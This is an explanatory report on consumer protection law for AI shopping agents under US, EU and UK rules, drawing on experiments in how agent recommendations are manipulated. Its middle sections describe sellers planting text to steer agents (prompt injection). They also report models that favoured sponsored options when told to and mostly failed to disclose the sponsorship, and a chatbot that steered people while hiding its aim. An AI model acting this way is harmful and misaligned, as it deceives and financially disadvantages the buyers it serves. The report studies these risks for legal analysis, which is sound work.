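# How consumer protection law applies to AI agents that recommend and buy products

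## What shopping agents do and which laws they meet

A shopping agent is AI software that searches for products on a consumer's behalf and recommends them, buys them, or both. Consumer protection law governs how businesses may deal with people who buy for private purposes. It covers what a business must tell them, which selling tactics it may not use, and what they can claim when something goes wrong. Legislators wrote most of those rules for a person who reads a product page, makes a choice and clicks a button. When a shopping agent does some or all of this instead, it is harder to tell which business owes the buyer what.

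One purchase can involve several businesses. The agent provider offers the shopping agent to consumers, whether or not it built the underlying AI model. The seller sells the product. A marketplace is a site where many sellers offer products, and its operator may not sell any itself. Under EU and UK law, anyone who deals with consumers for business purposes is a "trader", so all of these businesses can be traders in the same sale.

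### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a woman tells her agent to find a cordless vacuum cleaner that picks up dog hair, costs less than $250 and arrives by Friday. She controls that instruction, but the agent provider decides what the software stores about her and which standing instructions it runs under.

The agent then searches the sources its provider has chosen, such as a search engine, product data from partner shops, or live websites. Sellers and marketplaces choose whether to give it access. Steele reported in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) that Amazon moved almost immediately to block Muse, the agent of Facebook's owner Meta, and that United Airlines announced limits on agents' access to its platforms in November 2026. "The best deal" may therefore mean the best deal among the shops that admit the agent, and the buyer will not know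 this unless someone tells her.

The listings and reviews come next, and control over them is divided among the most parties. Sellers write the listings, customers or people posing as customers write the reviews, and a marketplace decides which reviews appear first. Anyone who can put text on those pages can get it to the agent.

The agent provider controls the ranking. Its software weighs a vacuum cleaner's price against its suction and delivery date in a way that neither the buyer nor the seller can inspect. If the agent reads only the first page of a marketplace's results, the marketplace may already have narrowed the options. The provider also controls the recommendation, which may be only two lines giving the model, its $229 price and Thursday delivery.

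The buyer approves the purchase on a screen that the agent provider designed. In ChatGPT Wallet, the payment tool that OpenAI launched in November 2026, the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan, according to Steele. The wallet then charges the card using a payment token, a stand-in for the card number, and keeps a record of the purchase. The card network and the buyer's bank then control whether the payment goes through. The seller, or a marketplace that ships on its behalf, controls delivery.

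The buyer controlled two of these eight steps, the instruction and the approval. She may never have looked at the listing or any reviews.

### Kinds of shopping agent

Agents differ first in who runs them. Some belong to a seller or marketplace. Amazon's "Buy for Me", for example, lets customers buy from other shops' websites without leaving Amazon. Others, such as Muse and OpenAI's Dots (the personal agents inside ChatGPT), are independent of any shop. Browsers and operating systems can also contain agents, as Perplexity's Comet browser does, and these agents can use the pages and accounts the user already has open.

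A shopping agent that is independent of any marketplace can still have a financial interest in what people buy. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026), and most of Meta's income comes from advertisers. Buyers can easily see why a marketplace's agent would favour the marketplace, but an independent agent's incentives depend on contracts that buyers never see.

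Agents also differ in how much of the purchase they handle. CMS's *AI shopping agents*, a law firm's guide to the UK rules, separates agents that assist from agents that execute the transaction. For legal purposes it helps to divide execution in two, which gives three levels: advice, after which the human buys; purchase with approval, in which the agent prepares the order and the human confirms it; and purchase without approval. In CMS's example of the third level, a user asks for a blue men's T-shirt in XL, from any store, for £30 to £40, on a stored credit card, and the agent orders one without anyone looking at the actual shirt first.

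For now, users must still approve purchases made through ChatGPT Wallet. OpenAI says it expects users to eventually delegate purchases entirely, within limits on spending, product category or time period. Some people already let other agents buy for them. CMS says it is increasingly common for users of OpenClaw, a personal agent, to give the software a prepaid debit card.

### How widely people use them

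Meta released Muse on 8 September 2026. Two weeks later it led Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*. By 21 October more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set it up, Osmonbekov reported from Meta's earnings call. A quarter of them used it daily, shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was more than $200.

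Dots began in September as a feature of ChatGPT's most expensive personal plan. On 2 December OpenAI opened it to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and extended it to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Its examples include an agent that notices a price cut on a television its user has just bought and starts a refund request once the user approves. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reported that the wallet was extended to Plus users in the US only. European and British law will therefore apply to Dots mainly as an adviser at first, while American law already has to cover payments as well.

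People use shopping agents mostly for advice. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, many of whom research products there. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to US retail sites from AI services rose 91% from the year before and were 72% more likely than other visits to end in a purchase. Adobe counts people who click a link, so its figures describe shoppers who took advice and then made any purchase themselves.

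Purchases by AI agents are growing very fast from almost nothing. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that agents' orders in the week of Black Friday were 197 times the level of the previous peak season, though Forter sells fraud protection to online shops and counts only orders in its own network. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that over half of that day's shoppers used AI to choose products, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150. For consumer law, misleading recommendations are therefore already a widespread problem, while purchases that no human approved are a small problem that may grow.

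### What consumer law requires

Dickinson (2025), in *Consumer Rights and Algorithms*, traces the core of consumer law, that sellers must deal honestly and buyers must look after their own interests, to fifteenth-century English disputes over undelivered wool and spoiled wine. Modern statutes in the US, the EU and the UK build on these principles in similar ways. They ban deception and other unfair conduct, and they prohibit certain practices outright, such as falsely claiming that an offer is about to end. They also require businesses to give certain information before a sale, and they set remedies ranging from refunds to fines.

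In the US the central provision is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, with a separate test for each word. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it meets two conditions:

- it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances;
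- it is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do.

To prove deception, the FTC does not have to show that the business meant to mislead or that anyone lost money. If an agent tells a shopper that a vacuum cleaner has "the best reviews under $250", when the agent's provider moved it to the top because the seller paid, the FTC could easily argue that the claim is deceptive.

The statute sets three conditions for unfairness: the practice must do consumers substantial injury, or be likely to; they must have no reasonable way of avoiding it; and any benefits to them or to competition must not outweigh it. A small loss to each of many people can count as substantial injury. An agent that regularly ordered the same item twice, and gave its users no practical way to notice or stop it, could be unfair even if everything it displayed were true.

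The EU's general law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (UCPD), treats a practice as a misleading action if it contains false information, or presents even correct information in a way likely to deceive the average consumer, about matters such as the product's main characteristics or price. A misleading omission leaves out, hides or obscures material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision. Failing to make clear that a message is commercial is also a misleading omission, unless the context shows it. Actions and omissions are misleading only if they are also likely to cause the consumer to take a "transactional decision" that they would not otherwise have taken. The EU's Court of Justice reads that phrase broadly, and held in 2013 that it covers the decision to enter a shop. The UCPD also bans aggressive selling, and conduct that falls short of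 professional diligence and materially distorts consumers' behaviour.

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (DMCC Act) keeps tests close to these but is stricter about omitted information. CMS explains that when an agent names a machine and a price and offers to buy it, the offer must come with certain facts, among them the main characteristics, the total price, the seller's identity and any right to cancel. An agent provider that leaves them out may be in breach even if the omission harmed no one.

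All these tests rely on an imagined buyer. US law uses the reasonable consumer, while EU and UK law uses the average consumer, whom the EU courts describe as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". If a business aims a practice at a particular group, such as children, the test is how an ordinary member of that group would react. In *Compass Banca* (2024) the Court of Justice made the standard more realistic by accepting that an average consumer can have cognitive biases, such as being swayed by how a choice is framed. But every version of the standard assumes a human consumer, and no court has settled whether the law needs a standard for an average shopping agent, or what that standard would be.

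Who owes these duties depends on the type of rule. The bans on deception and unfairness also apply to companies other than the seller. In the UK, CMS points out, a "commercial practice" includes any act by a trader that relates to the promotion or supply of a product, which is wide enough to cover an agent provider's design choices. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 (CRD) and the UK's Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 set duties to inform the buyer just before an online order, but these bind only the trader that makes the contract, normally the seller. So the seller must show information on a screen that another company controls. CMS suggests that a provider whose design prevents the seller from complying may itself commit an unfair practice, though it calls the application of UK law to agents "uncertain and untested". The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces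 the DMCC Act, has issued guidance on AI agents, but this does not have the force of a ruling.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal of 11 November 2026, would repeal the UCPD and move its substance into a regulation. The UCPD is a directive, so it takes effect through the national laws of the 27 member states, whereas a regulation applies directly. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the more important reason for the switch is that the Commission wants to pursue some infringements itself, which it can do only under directly applicable rules. At present it coordinates national authorities in consumer cases but cannot enforce these rules directly, as Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) notes.

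The Digital Fairness Act (DFA) would also add nearly twenty new obligations for digital selling. They cover, among other things, dark patterns (interface designs that deceive or manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make), influencer marketing, personalised advertising and prices, and subscriptions. The proposal also deals with automated purchases. Breaching any of the obligations would count as unfair in itself, so an authority would not have to prove that the breach distorted anyone's decision. Companion proposals would amend the CRD and rewrite the rules on cooperation between enforcers.

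The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions, and both must agree on a text before any of this becomes law. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes as short for the redesign required. Negotiations on a law of this size seldom take less than a year, so the DFA is unlikely to bind anyone before late 2028, and the UCPD applies until then.

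The penalties vary a good deal from one instrument to another.

| Instrument | Who enforces it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| US: Section 5 | FTC | None for breach of Section 5 alone; up to $53,088 per violation (2025 rate) for breaking an FTC order, or for knowingly breaking an FTC rule |
| US: state consumer laws | State attorneys general; in most states buyers can also sue | Varies; in California up to $2,500 per violation |
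| EU: UCPD and CRD | National authorities and courts | Set nationally; in coordinated cross-border cases the maximum must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned |
| EU: Digital Services Act (duties of online platforms) | The Commission for the largest platforms, national regulators for the rest | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| EU: DFA (proposed) | National authorities; the Commission for EU-wide infringements | 6% of worldwide annual turnover for Commission fines; national maximum of at least 4%, as under the UCPD |
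| UK: DMCC Act | CMA, without going to court first | £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

An American buyer cannot sue under Section 5. To get her own money back in court, she has to rely on state law or her contract.

### The human reader behind the tests

Each of these tests depends on a human consumer. A practice is deceptive only if it is likely to mislead consumers, and an omission matters because the consumer needed the missing fact. Even the unfairness test, which requires no falsehood, depends on what people could reasonably have avoided. In The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, the law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher describe the shared premise: "Somewhere in the transaction, a person is deliberating." They argue that this premise may no longer hold when an agent shops.

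According to the Black Friday figures, nearly all buyers still place their own orders, but agents change what buyers read before deciding. Suppose a vacuum cleaner's listing exaggerated its suction and a paid stranger wrote its best reviews. The buyer read neither the listing nor the reviews, only a two-line summary from her agent, which may have fairly reflected what the agent found. The seller's false claim reached only the software, and the summary came from a company that had not invented the claim. If she had let the agent buy without asking her, she would have read nothing, and a court assessing what she saw and understood would first have to decide whether to treat the information her agent processed as information she had received.

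## How an agent's recommendation can be manipulated, and by how much

A recommendation is manipulated when it has been changed by something the buyer did not ask for and cannot see, such as a payment, a fake review or text planted for the agent. In the vacuum cleaner example, the agent provider, the seller and the marketplace could each have changed the two lines the shopper read.

All of them reach the agent through the text it reads. A shopping agent runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model receives the provider's instructions, the buyer's request and the product pages as one long stretch of text, and bases its answer on all of it. Developers train models to give instructions more authority than words on a web page, but this training sometimes fails. Even when it works, the model usually has only the page to judge the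 product by, so changing the page can change which product it chooses.

### The ACES experiments

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) measured these influences in a mock online shop called ACES. The agent saw a page of eight products, based on real Amazon listings and arranged in two rows of four, and had to pick one that would suit a typical person. For each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They randomized the products' positions, prices, ratings and review counts, as well as labels such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick" (the marketplace's own endorsement). Because positions were random, if the agent chose products in the top row more often, the row itself was the cause.

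The researchers then fitted a standard model of choice, which scores each product by adding up weights for its position, labels, price, rating and reviews. The chance that the agent picks a product is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. The weights can be used to convert any advantage into an equivalent difference in price. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224 to a product's score, while price subtracted 1.623 times its logarithm. A product moved to the top row could therefore cost e^(1.224/1.623), or about 2.1 times, as much and still be picked as often.

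The table gives the price increase that would cancel out each advantage.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from bottom row to top row | about 100% | about 100% | 17% |
| Gain the "Overall Pick" label | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | about 33% | 67% | about 25% |
| Number of reviews doubles | 19% | 37% | 17% |

All three models favoured products in the top row, but they differed on columns. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the far left, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand side. All three were slightly less likely to choose a product labelled "Sponsored", and the label cut a 10% chance of selection to between 8% and 9%. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and they still favoured certain positions when they received a plain ranked list of data instead of a picture of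 a page.

In a further experiment, Allouah and colleagues gave one seller an AI model to rewrite its product description. The model received data on how often the buying agent chose each competitor, along with instructions not to invent features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one phone cover gained 23.6 points. Trying a rewrite is still attractive to a seller because it costs almost nothing.

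### What sellers can do with words

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how large a price increase a single sentence in a listing can offset. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, added a sentence to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" offset an increase of 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. "A popular choice" offset less than 1%.

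An endorsement from audio experts raised the price GPT-4o would accept by 19.8% for headphones and by about 2% for a coffee machine, so the claim's relevance to the product made some difference. "Only a few left in stock", a common sales line for people, raised it by just 1.6%. The largest effect was 22.3%, for headphones described as kept by "9 out of 10 buyers" rather than returned by 1 in 10, although both descriptions give the same information.

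The effects were different in other models. The claim about 10,000 customers was worth only 1.8% with Claude Sonnet, and the two ways of describing returns made no difference to the choices of Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta. Amazon's small Nova Micro kept choosing some of the products at more than twice the price, mainly because price had little effect on its choices. A test of one shopping agent is therefore weak evidence of how another will behave.

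Buecheler and colleagues treated every sentence as true, and the models could not check them. If a seller wrote "100,000 customers" about a product that had sold forty, that would be an ordinary false claim, though made to an AI agent. The sentence about returns is harder to judge, since it is accurate and sellers have always chosen flattering words. Under the UCPD, even accurate information can mislead, but the buyer may never have seen this sentence.

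Fake reviews change the numbers that agents weigh most heavily. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) describes an experiment in which twelve models chose among five invented hotels with randomly assigned features. A top guest rating made a hotel 31.6 percentage points more likely to be recommended, and a high price made it less likely by about the same amount. More reviews added 8.3 points, while a visible reply from management added nothing. Neither this experiment nor ACES used fake reviews, but both show what a seller could gain by inflating a rating.

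Sellers can also attempt prompt injection, placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) tested a mild form of prompt injection on an assistant running GPT-5. The planted text came from an outside business that knew nothing about the user, and it left the facts about every option unchanged. Six other models played the users. Compared with neutral text, the planted text made them more likely to authorise the business's preferred option in all 18 combinations of user model and test environment. The average increases in the three environments were 77, 47 and 34 percentage points.

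The assistant put the option first and kept adapting its case for it as the conversation continued, so asking for the user's approval offered limited protection. However, the users were simulated by models, and people may be harder to persuade. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a study of commercial influence on shopping agents, warns that simulated users are generally unreliable substitutes for humans.

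Some evidence comes from AI search assistants in public use. Buecheler and colleagues cite earlier work in which specially written web pages made these assistants promote one seller's products and discredit its competitors'. As more sellers used the technique, the assistants recommended all of the products less often, so all the sellers ended up worse off even though each had a reason to use it.

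### When the seller has an agent too

Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, ran 720 conversations about wireless headphones between a buyer's agent and a seller's agent. In half of them, the buyer's agent had a description of its customer, such as a consultant who travels often, but was given no budget. Another model then read the conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay. Its estimates were off by $48 on average and rose almost dollar for dollar with the true figures, which ranged from $50 to $500.

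In the other half, the buyer's agent had a budget in dollars and was told to keep it secret. The estimates rose by only 21 cents for each extra dollar of budget. Information leaked through the kinds of questions the agents asked, and deleting personal details from the transcripts barely reduced the leak. A seller could use such an estimate to offer a more expensive product or quote a higher price, but Alavi and Nozari measured only the leak, not overcharging.

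Simulations of whole markets rest on more assumptions. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates an agent that scores products with a formula. A good position can add 1.30 to a product's score, while ordinary differences in quality and price account for about 0.15. The position figure comes partly from ACES. Whoever controls the ranking will benefit in a market simulated this way, so the simulation's relevance to real markets depends on whether current agents are still that sensitive to position.

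### What marketplaces can do with position and labels

Language models give some parts of a long text more weight than others, and they tend to choose the first option listed when the options look alike. In trials by Buecheler and colleagues, GPT-4o chose the first of two products 56% of the time, and about 65% of the time when the added sentence had little influence.

Newer studies mostly find smaller effects than ACES did. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared five models with data on human shoppers over 7,000 sessions. The agents looked at more products than people do and were less likely to skip one because it ranked low. Position affected the final choice mainly when the model was set to reason less before answering. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) also reports low position bias in most of the models it tested, and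 more in humans.

In the hotel experiment, the top position was worth about $12 a night on average, but one model's preference for it was roughly ten times as strong as the average. Buecheler and colleagues estimated that the first slot was worth 3.2% of the price or less with models that respond well to price, and more than 80% with two small models. The doubling in ACES is therefore probably too high for a capable model that has time to reason, but it may be realistic for an agent built to be fast and cheap. The agent provider chooses which kind to build and pays for any extra computing.

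Marketplaces already sell good positions to advertisers, usually with a "Sponsored" label attached. In ACES, the label made agents less likely to choose a product, but the position generally mattered more. The published weights imply that if a product with a 10% chance of being chosen in the bottom row bought the labelled place directly above, its chance would rise to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 20% with GPT-4.1, but by less than one percentage point with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent sees the label, but its two-line summary for the buyer can easily leave it out.

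A marketplace's own endorsement has an even larger effect. An "Overall Pick" badge raised the same 10% chance to 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the researchers had assigned it at random. A marketplace that gave such a badge to its own brand, or to sellers who paid for it, could redirect many purchases without changing the text of any listing. Page design can also steer agents. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that six leading models were highly susceptible to nudges built into an interface.

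### What agent providers can do with instructions

The agent provider can steer recommendations directly, by filtering the products before the model sees them or by writing its preference into the standing instructions, which the model is trained to follow. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but did not require it. Each model chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price.

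Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. When the user had already chosen another airline and a model brought up a sponsored one anyway, it often failed to mention the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 omitted it 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98%, so even a model that seldom recommends sponsored options may not disclose the sponsorship when it does.

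*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the models only followed their instructions and that the cheapest flight is not always the best one. Both points are fair. The experiment does not show that any company steers its users, and a wealthy traveller might well prefer the more expensive airline. But it matters for consumer law that the models followed instructions so readily, because one sentence from a provider can change recommendations to millions of people, and the model will often not disclose this to them.

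*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models. The ten openly available models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. GPT-4o did so in 45% of trials, compared with about 71% implied by the original results, possibly because OpenAI had updated it in between. Three small technical flaws in the team's first attempt had each moved a result by tens of percentage points. The general finding held up, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

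The team also found that users could defend themselves by asking for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation. The rate then fell from 47% to 1% for the ten open models and from 53% to zero for the two from OpenAI. Few buyers will think to ask, but a provider could include such a table by default. In another test, a user in financial distress asked for advice and the sponsors were payday lenders. Both OpenAI models promoted a lender every time, and a table would not help in that situation.

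A provider could also steer people unintentionally. Companies often test two versions of a message and keep the one that sells more. *TourMart* (2026), a study of commissions in AI travel agents, points out that sales rise in the same way whether a message leads the traveller to a better match or to a worse one that pays more commission. A provider that earns a fee on each sale, as Meta plans to with Muse, could therefore start favouring more profitable recommendations through routine tuning alone.

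### Effects on real people and newer models

The results so far concern choices by software. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested people instead. Each of the 2,012 participants chose an e-book to receive from a catalogue in which the researchers had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22% of people chose one, which is close to chance. With a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, a similar 27% did. When the chatbot was instructed to persuade, 61% did.

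Warning people and labelling the sponsored books reduced the share of people who chose one only to 55%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its aim, 41% still chose a sponsored book, and only 15% of the people in that group noticed any bias.

It is less clear that anyone was worse off. Salvi and colleagues let participants swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the rest. Once participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points. A free e-book is a weak test of harm, and the sponsored titles were chosen at random, so they were no worse than the others. In real shops, the products with the largest advertising budgets or commissions may be worse value. None of these experiments measured how much a real buyer lost by paying for such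 a product, and a court would need that figure to set compensation.

The other gap is that the steering experiments don't cover newer models. The most recent commercial models they name, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, are about a year old. In ACES, an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its position bias from the bottom row to the top. *Brand Visibility for Agentic Commerce (BVAC)*, from the marketing site Agile Brand Guide, reports that in a later round of the study, one fitness tracker's share of purchases rose from 45% under Claude Sonnet 4 to 77% under Claude Opus 4.5, but fell from 25% under GPT-4.1 to 6% under GPT-5.1. Many models have been susceptible to wording, ratings and instructions, and this will probably persist in some form, but the percentages from these studies are not reliable estimates for agents on sale today.

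### Manipulation, error and bias

An agent can recommend a $249 vacuum cleaner when an equally good one costs $199, even if nobody has manipulated it. But if the seller planted text to influence the agent, or the agent's provider took a payment to favor the product, a business interfered with the choice for its own gain. Consumer law has rules aimed at this kind of interference, including bans on false claims and hidden advertising.

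The agent may also have made a mistake. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest of several otherwise identical products in about 9% of trials when the price gap was small. In one task in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), an assistant must order a $62 set of candles, and a code for 15% off appears only on the cart page. An agent that overlooks the code costs its user $9.30, even though it took no hidden payment and the seller did not lie. The legal questions are then what the provider promised and whether its service was good enough. A provider that advertises "always the lowest price" could still be liable for deception, even if it did not intend to deceive.

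Bias is a consistent tendency of the model, such as favouring the first product or the most popular one. *LLM Biases* (2026) describes both as widely discussed flaws built into models. Advertising rules do not fit because nobody paid for the result. But bias is predictable, unlike an occasional error, and the provider can measure it and sometimes reduce it, for instance by letting the model reason longer. A provider that knows its agent favours the first product, and still presents the result as the buyer's best choice, is in a much weaker legal position than one whose agent misread a price. A marketplace can also turn the bias into manipulation by selling first place to a seller without the buyer's knowledge.

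The buyer sees the same two lines in every case. Asking the agent for its reasons may not help, because the models in the hotel experiment acted on list position without mentioning it. The buyer normally doesn't have the two things needed to find out what happened, which are the provider's standing instructions and a copy of the page as the agent read it.

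## Telling the buyer who pays for a recommendation

A shopper whose agent recommends a $229 vacuum cleaner cannot tell from the answer whether the seller paid for it. Consumer law deals with this mainly through disclosure: the business behind the recommendation has to tell her about the payment. The rules differ between the US, the EU and the UK, but an agent provider can work through all of them with the same four questions:

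1. Does the provider receive a payment from the seller, or have some other link to it?
2. Would the link matter to a buyer?
3. What must the provider tell the buyer about it?
4. Where and when must the buyer see or hear this?

Four kinds of commercial link between an agent's provider and a seller are common. The seller may pay a commission, a share of each sale the agent brings in. It may pay for sponsored placement, so that its product appears at all or ranks higher. The provider may recommend its own products, or those of a company in the same group. Or the seller may pay a checkout fee for using the provider's payment service. A checkout fee resembles the fee a shop pays to accept cards, but it gives the provider a reason to favour sellers that use its checkout, and to recommend a new vacuum cleaner when the old one only needs a new filter.

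### Material connections in US law

The FTC's Endorsement Guides (16 CFR Part 255, last revised in 2023) describe how the agency applies Section 5 to recommendations. The Guides themselves are not binding, so the FTC must still prove a breach of Section 5 in each case.

Under the Guides, a recommender must clearly and conspicuously disclose any material connection to the seller, meaning a link that could affect how much weight buyers give the recommendation. The recommender need not disclose a link that the audience would expect, but the duty applies if even a significant minority would not expect it. A provider therefore cannot rely on most users guessing that it earns commission. The provider does not have to reveal its commission rate, but it must tell buyers enough to judge how much the link matters.

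Online, the disclosure should be unavoidable, which rules out a notice behind a link or in the terms of service. It also has to use words people understand. *Endorsements on Social Media* (2018), a study of paid recommendations on YouTube and Pinterest, notes that the FTC considers the phrase "affiliate link" insufficient because many users don't know what it means.

The Guides give an example that resembles a shopping agent, a website that ranks wireless headphones and takes money from manufacturers for higher positions. The FTC regards that ranking as deceptive even if the site never claims to be independent. Disclosing that the site receives payments from manufacturers does not make the ranking acceptable, because the payments determine the order. If the site sells no positions and earns only referral commissions, a clear disclosure is enough. In 2020 the operator of LendEDU, a site that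 compared student loans and other financial products, agreed to pay $350,000 to settle FTC allegations that it sold positions in rankings it advertised as objective.

An agent provider should therefore ask whether the payment changed the recommendation before considering how to disclose it. If the agent calls a vacuum cleaner "the best under $250" and chose it because the seller paid, the claim is still false even if the agent adds "we may earn a commission."

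Whether an AI system can be an "endorser" is less certain. Under the Guides, an endorsement is a promotional message that consumers are likely to believe reflects the opinions, beliefs, findings or experience of someone other than the advertiser. Software arguably has no opinions or experience, and users know they are dealing with software. But the definition depends on what consumers believe, and since 2023 it has also covered endorsers that only appear to be a person, group or institution. The FTC made that change with fake reviewers and virtual influencers (computer-generated characters who promote products) in mind. Users may also take the agent's answer to be the findings of the company that runs it, and a company can be an endorser. No US court appears to have ruled on the question.

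A provider gains little by winning this argument, because Section 5 applies to deception whether or not there is an endorser. The recommendation implies that the agent picked the vacuum cleaner because it suited the buyer's request. If a commission influenced the choice and buyers would care about that, failing to disclose the commission is deceptive. FTC staff took a similar view in a 2023 blog post that advised companies to make clear which parts of an AI system's output are paid for.

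The FTC has since applied similar reasoning to undisclosed changes to AI outputs, which could break consumer protection law under a proposed policy statement reported in PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026). The FTC was concerned with developers who alter outputs to comply with state AI laws, but an instruction to favour sellers that pay commission also alters outputs without the user's knowledge. New York regulators want to know who pays when AI assistants recommend credit cards and bank accounts, according to PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026).

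### Paid ranking in EU law

Since May 2022 the UCPD has banned traders from answering a consumer's online search query with results that include advertising or paid-for higher rankings without disclosing them. The directive lists this practice as unfair in all circumstances, so an authority does not have to show that disclosure would have changed anyone's choice.

The payment can be indirect, such as a higher commission rate in return for a higher position. General charges such as listing or membership fees do not count, provided they are not meant to raise a product's ranking. A checkout fee that every seller pays at the same rate is probably outside the ban for the same reason. If the agent favours sellers that pay the fee over those that don't, the provider has a much weaker case that the fee is outside the ban.

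The ban was written with lists of results in mind, and the Court of Justice has not decided whether a two-line answer from an agent counts as "search results". It probably should, since an agent that compares fifty vacuum cleaners and reports one of them has still ranked them. If a court disagreed, hiding the commission could still be a misleading omission, but the authority would then have to show that it was likely to affect the average consumer's decision.

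The UCPD also requires information about ranking even when nobody has paid. A trader that lets consumers search among products from different sellers must state the main criteria that determine the ranking and their relative importance. This information must be easy to reach from the results page. The duty applies wherever the consumer buys, so it can cover an agent that only gives advice. Online search engines are exempt because a separate EU regulation imposes a similar duty on them.

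This duty is difficult to meet with a language model because it has no list of criteria for the provider to disclose. In the hotel experiment described earlier, list position affected the models' choices, though they didn't mention it. But a provider does know which shops its agent searches, what its standing instructions favour and whether commissions affect the order. It can estimate the effect of other factors by randomizing prices, ratings and positions, as in the ACES study, and publish the results.

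The CRD adds duties for online marketplaces, which it defines as services that use software to let consumers make online contracts with other traders or consumers. An agent with a built-in checkout could fit that definition even though it looks nothing like Amazon. Its provider would then have to give the buyer the following before she is bound by the contract:

- the main ranking criteria;
- whether the seller is a trader, based on what the seller has declared;
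- a warning, if the seller is not a trader, that EU consumer rights do not apply to the sale;
- how the seller and the marketplace divide their obligations to the buyer.

### The dispute over the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has stricter rules on advertising. Article 26 requires online platforms to label each advertisement as such, name the business behind it, and explain the main reasons why the user is seeing it. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms how their recommender systems select and order content, and to tell users how they can change the settings.

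It is unclear whether any of this applies to agents. The DSA regulates "intermediary services", which carry or store other people's information. An online platform is an intermediary service that also spreads this information to the public. In a June 2026 analysis, the law firm Hogan Lovells finds that agents do not fit neatly into any of the basic categories. They may still count as online search engines, because the DSA defines these by function, as services that take a query and return results from across the web in any format, which could include conversation.

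OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, above the 45 million at which the strictest duties can apply. The Commission confirmed that it was assessing whether to designate ChatGPT as a very large search engine, but had announced no decision as of June 2026, according to Hogan Lovells.

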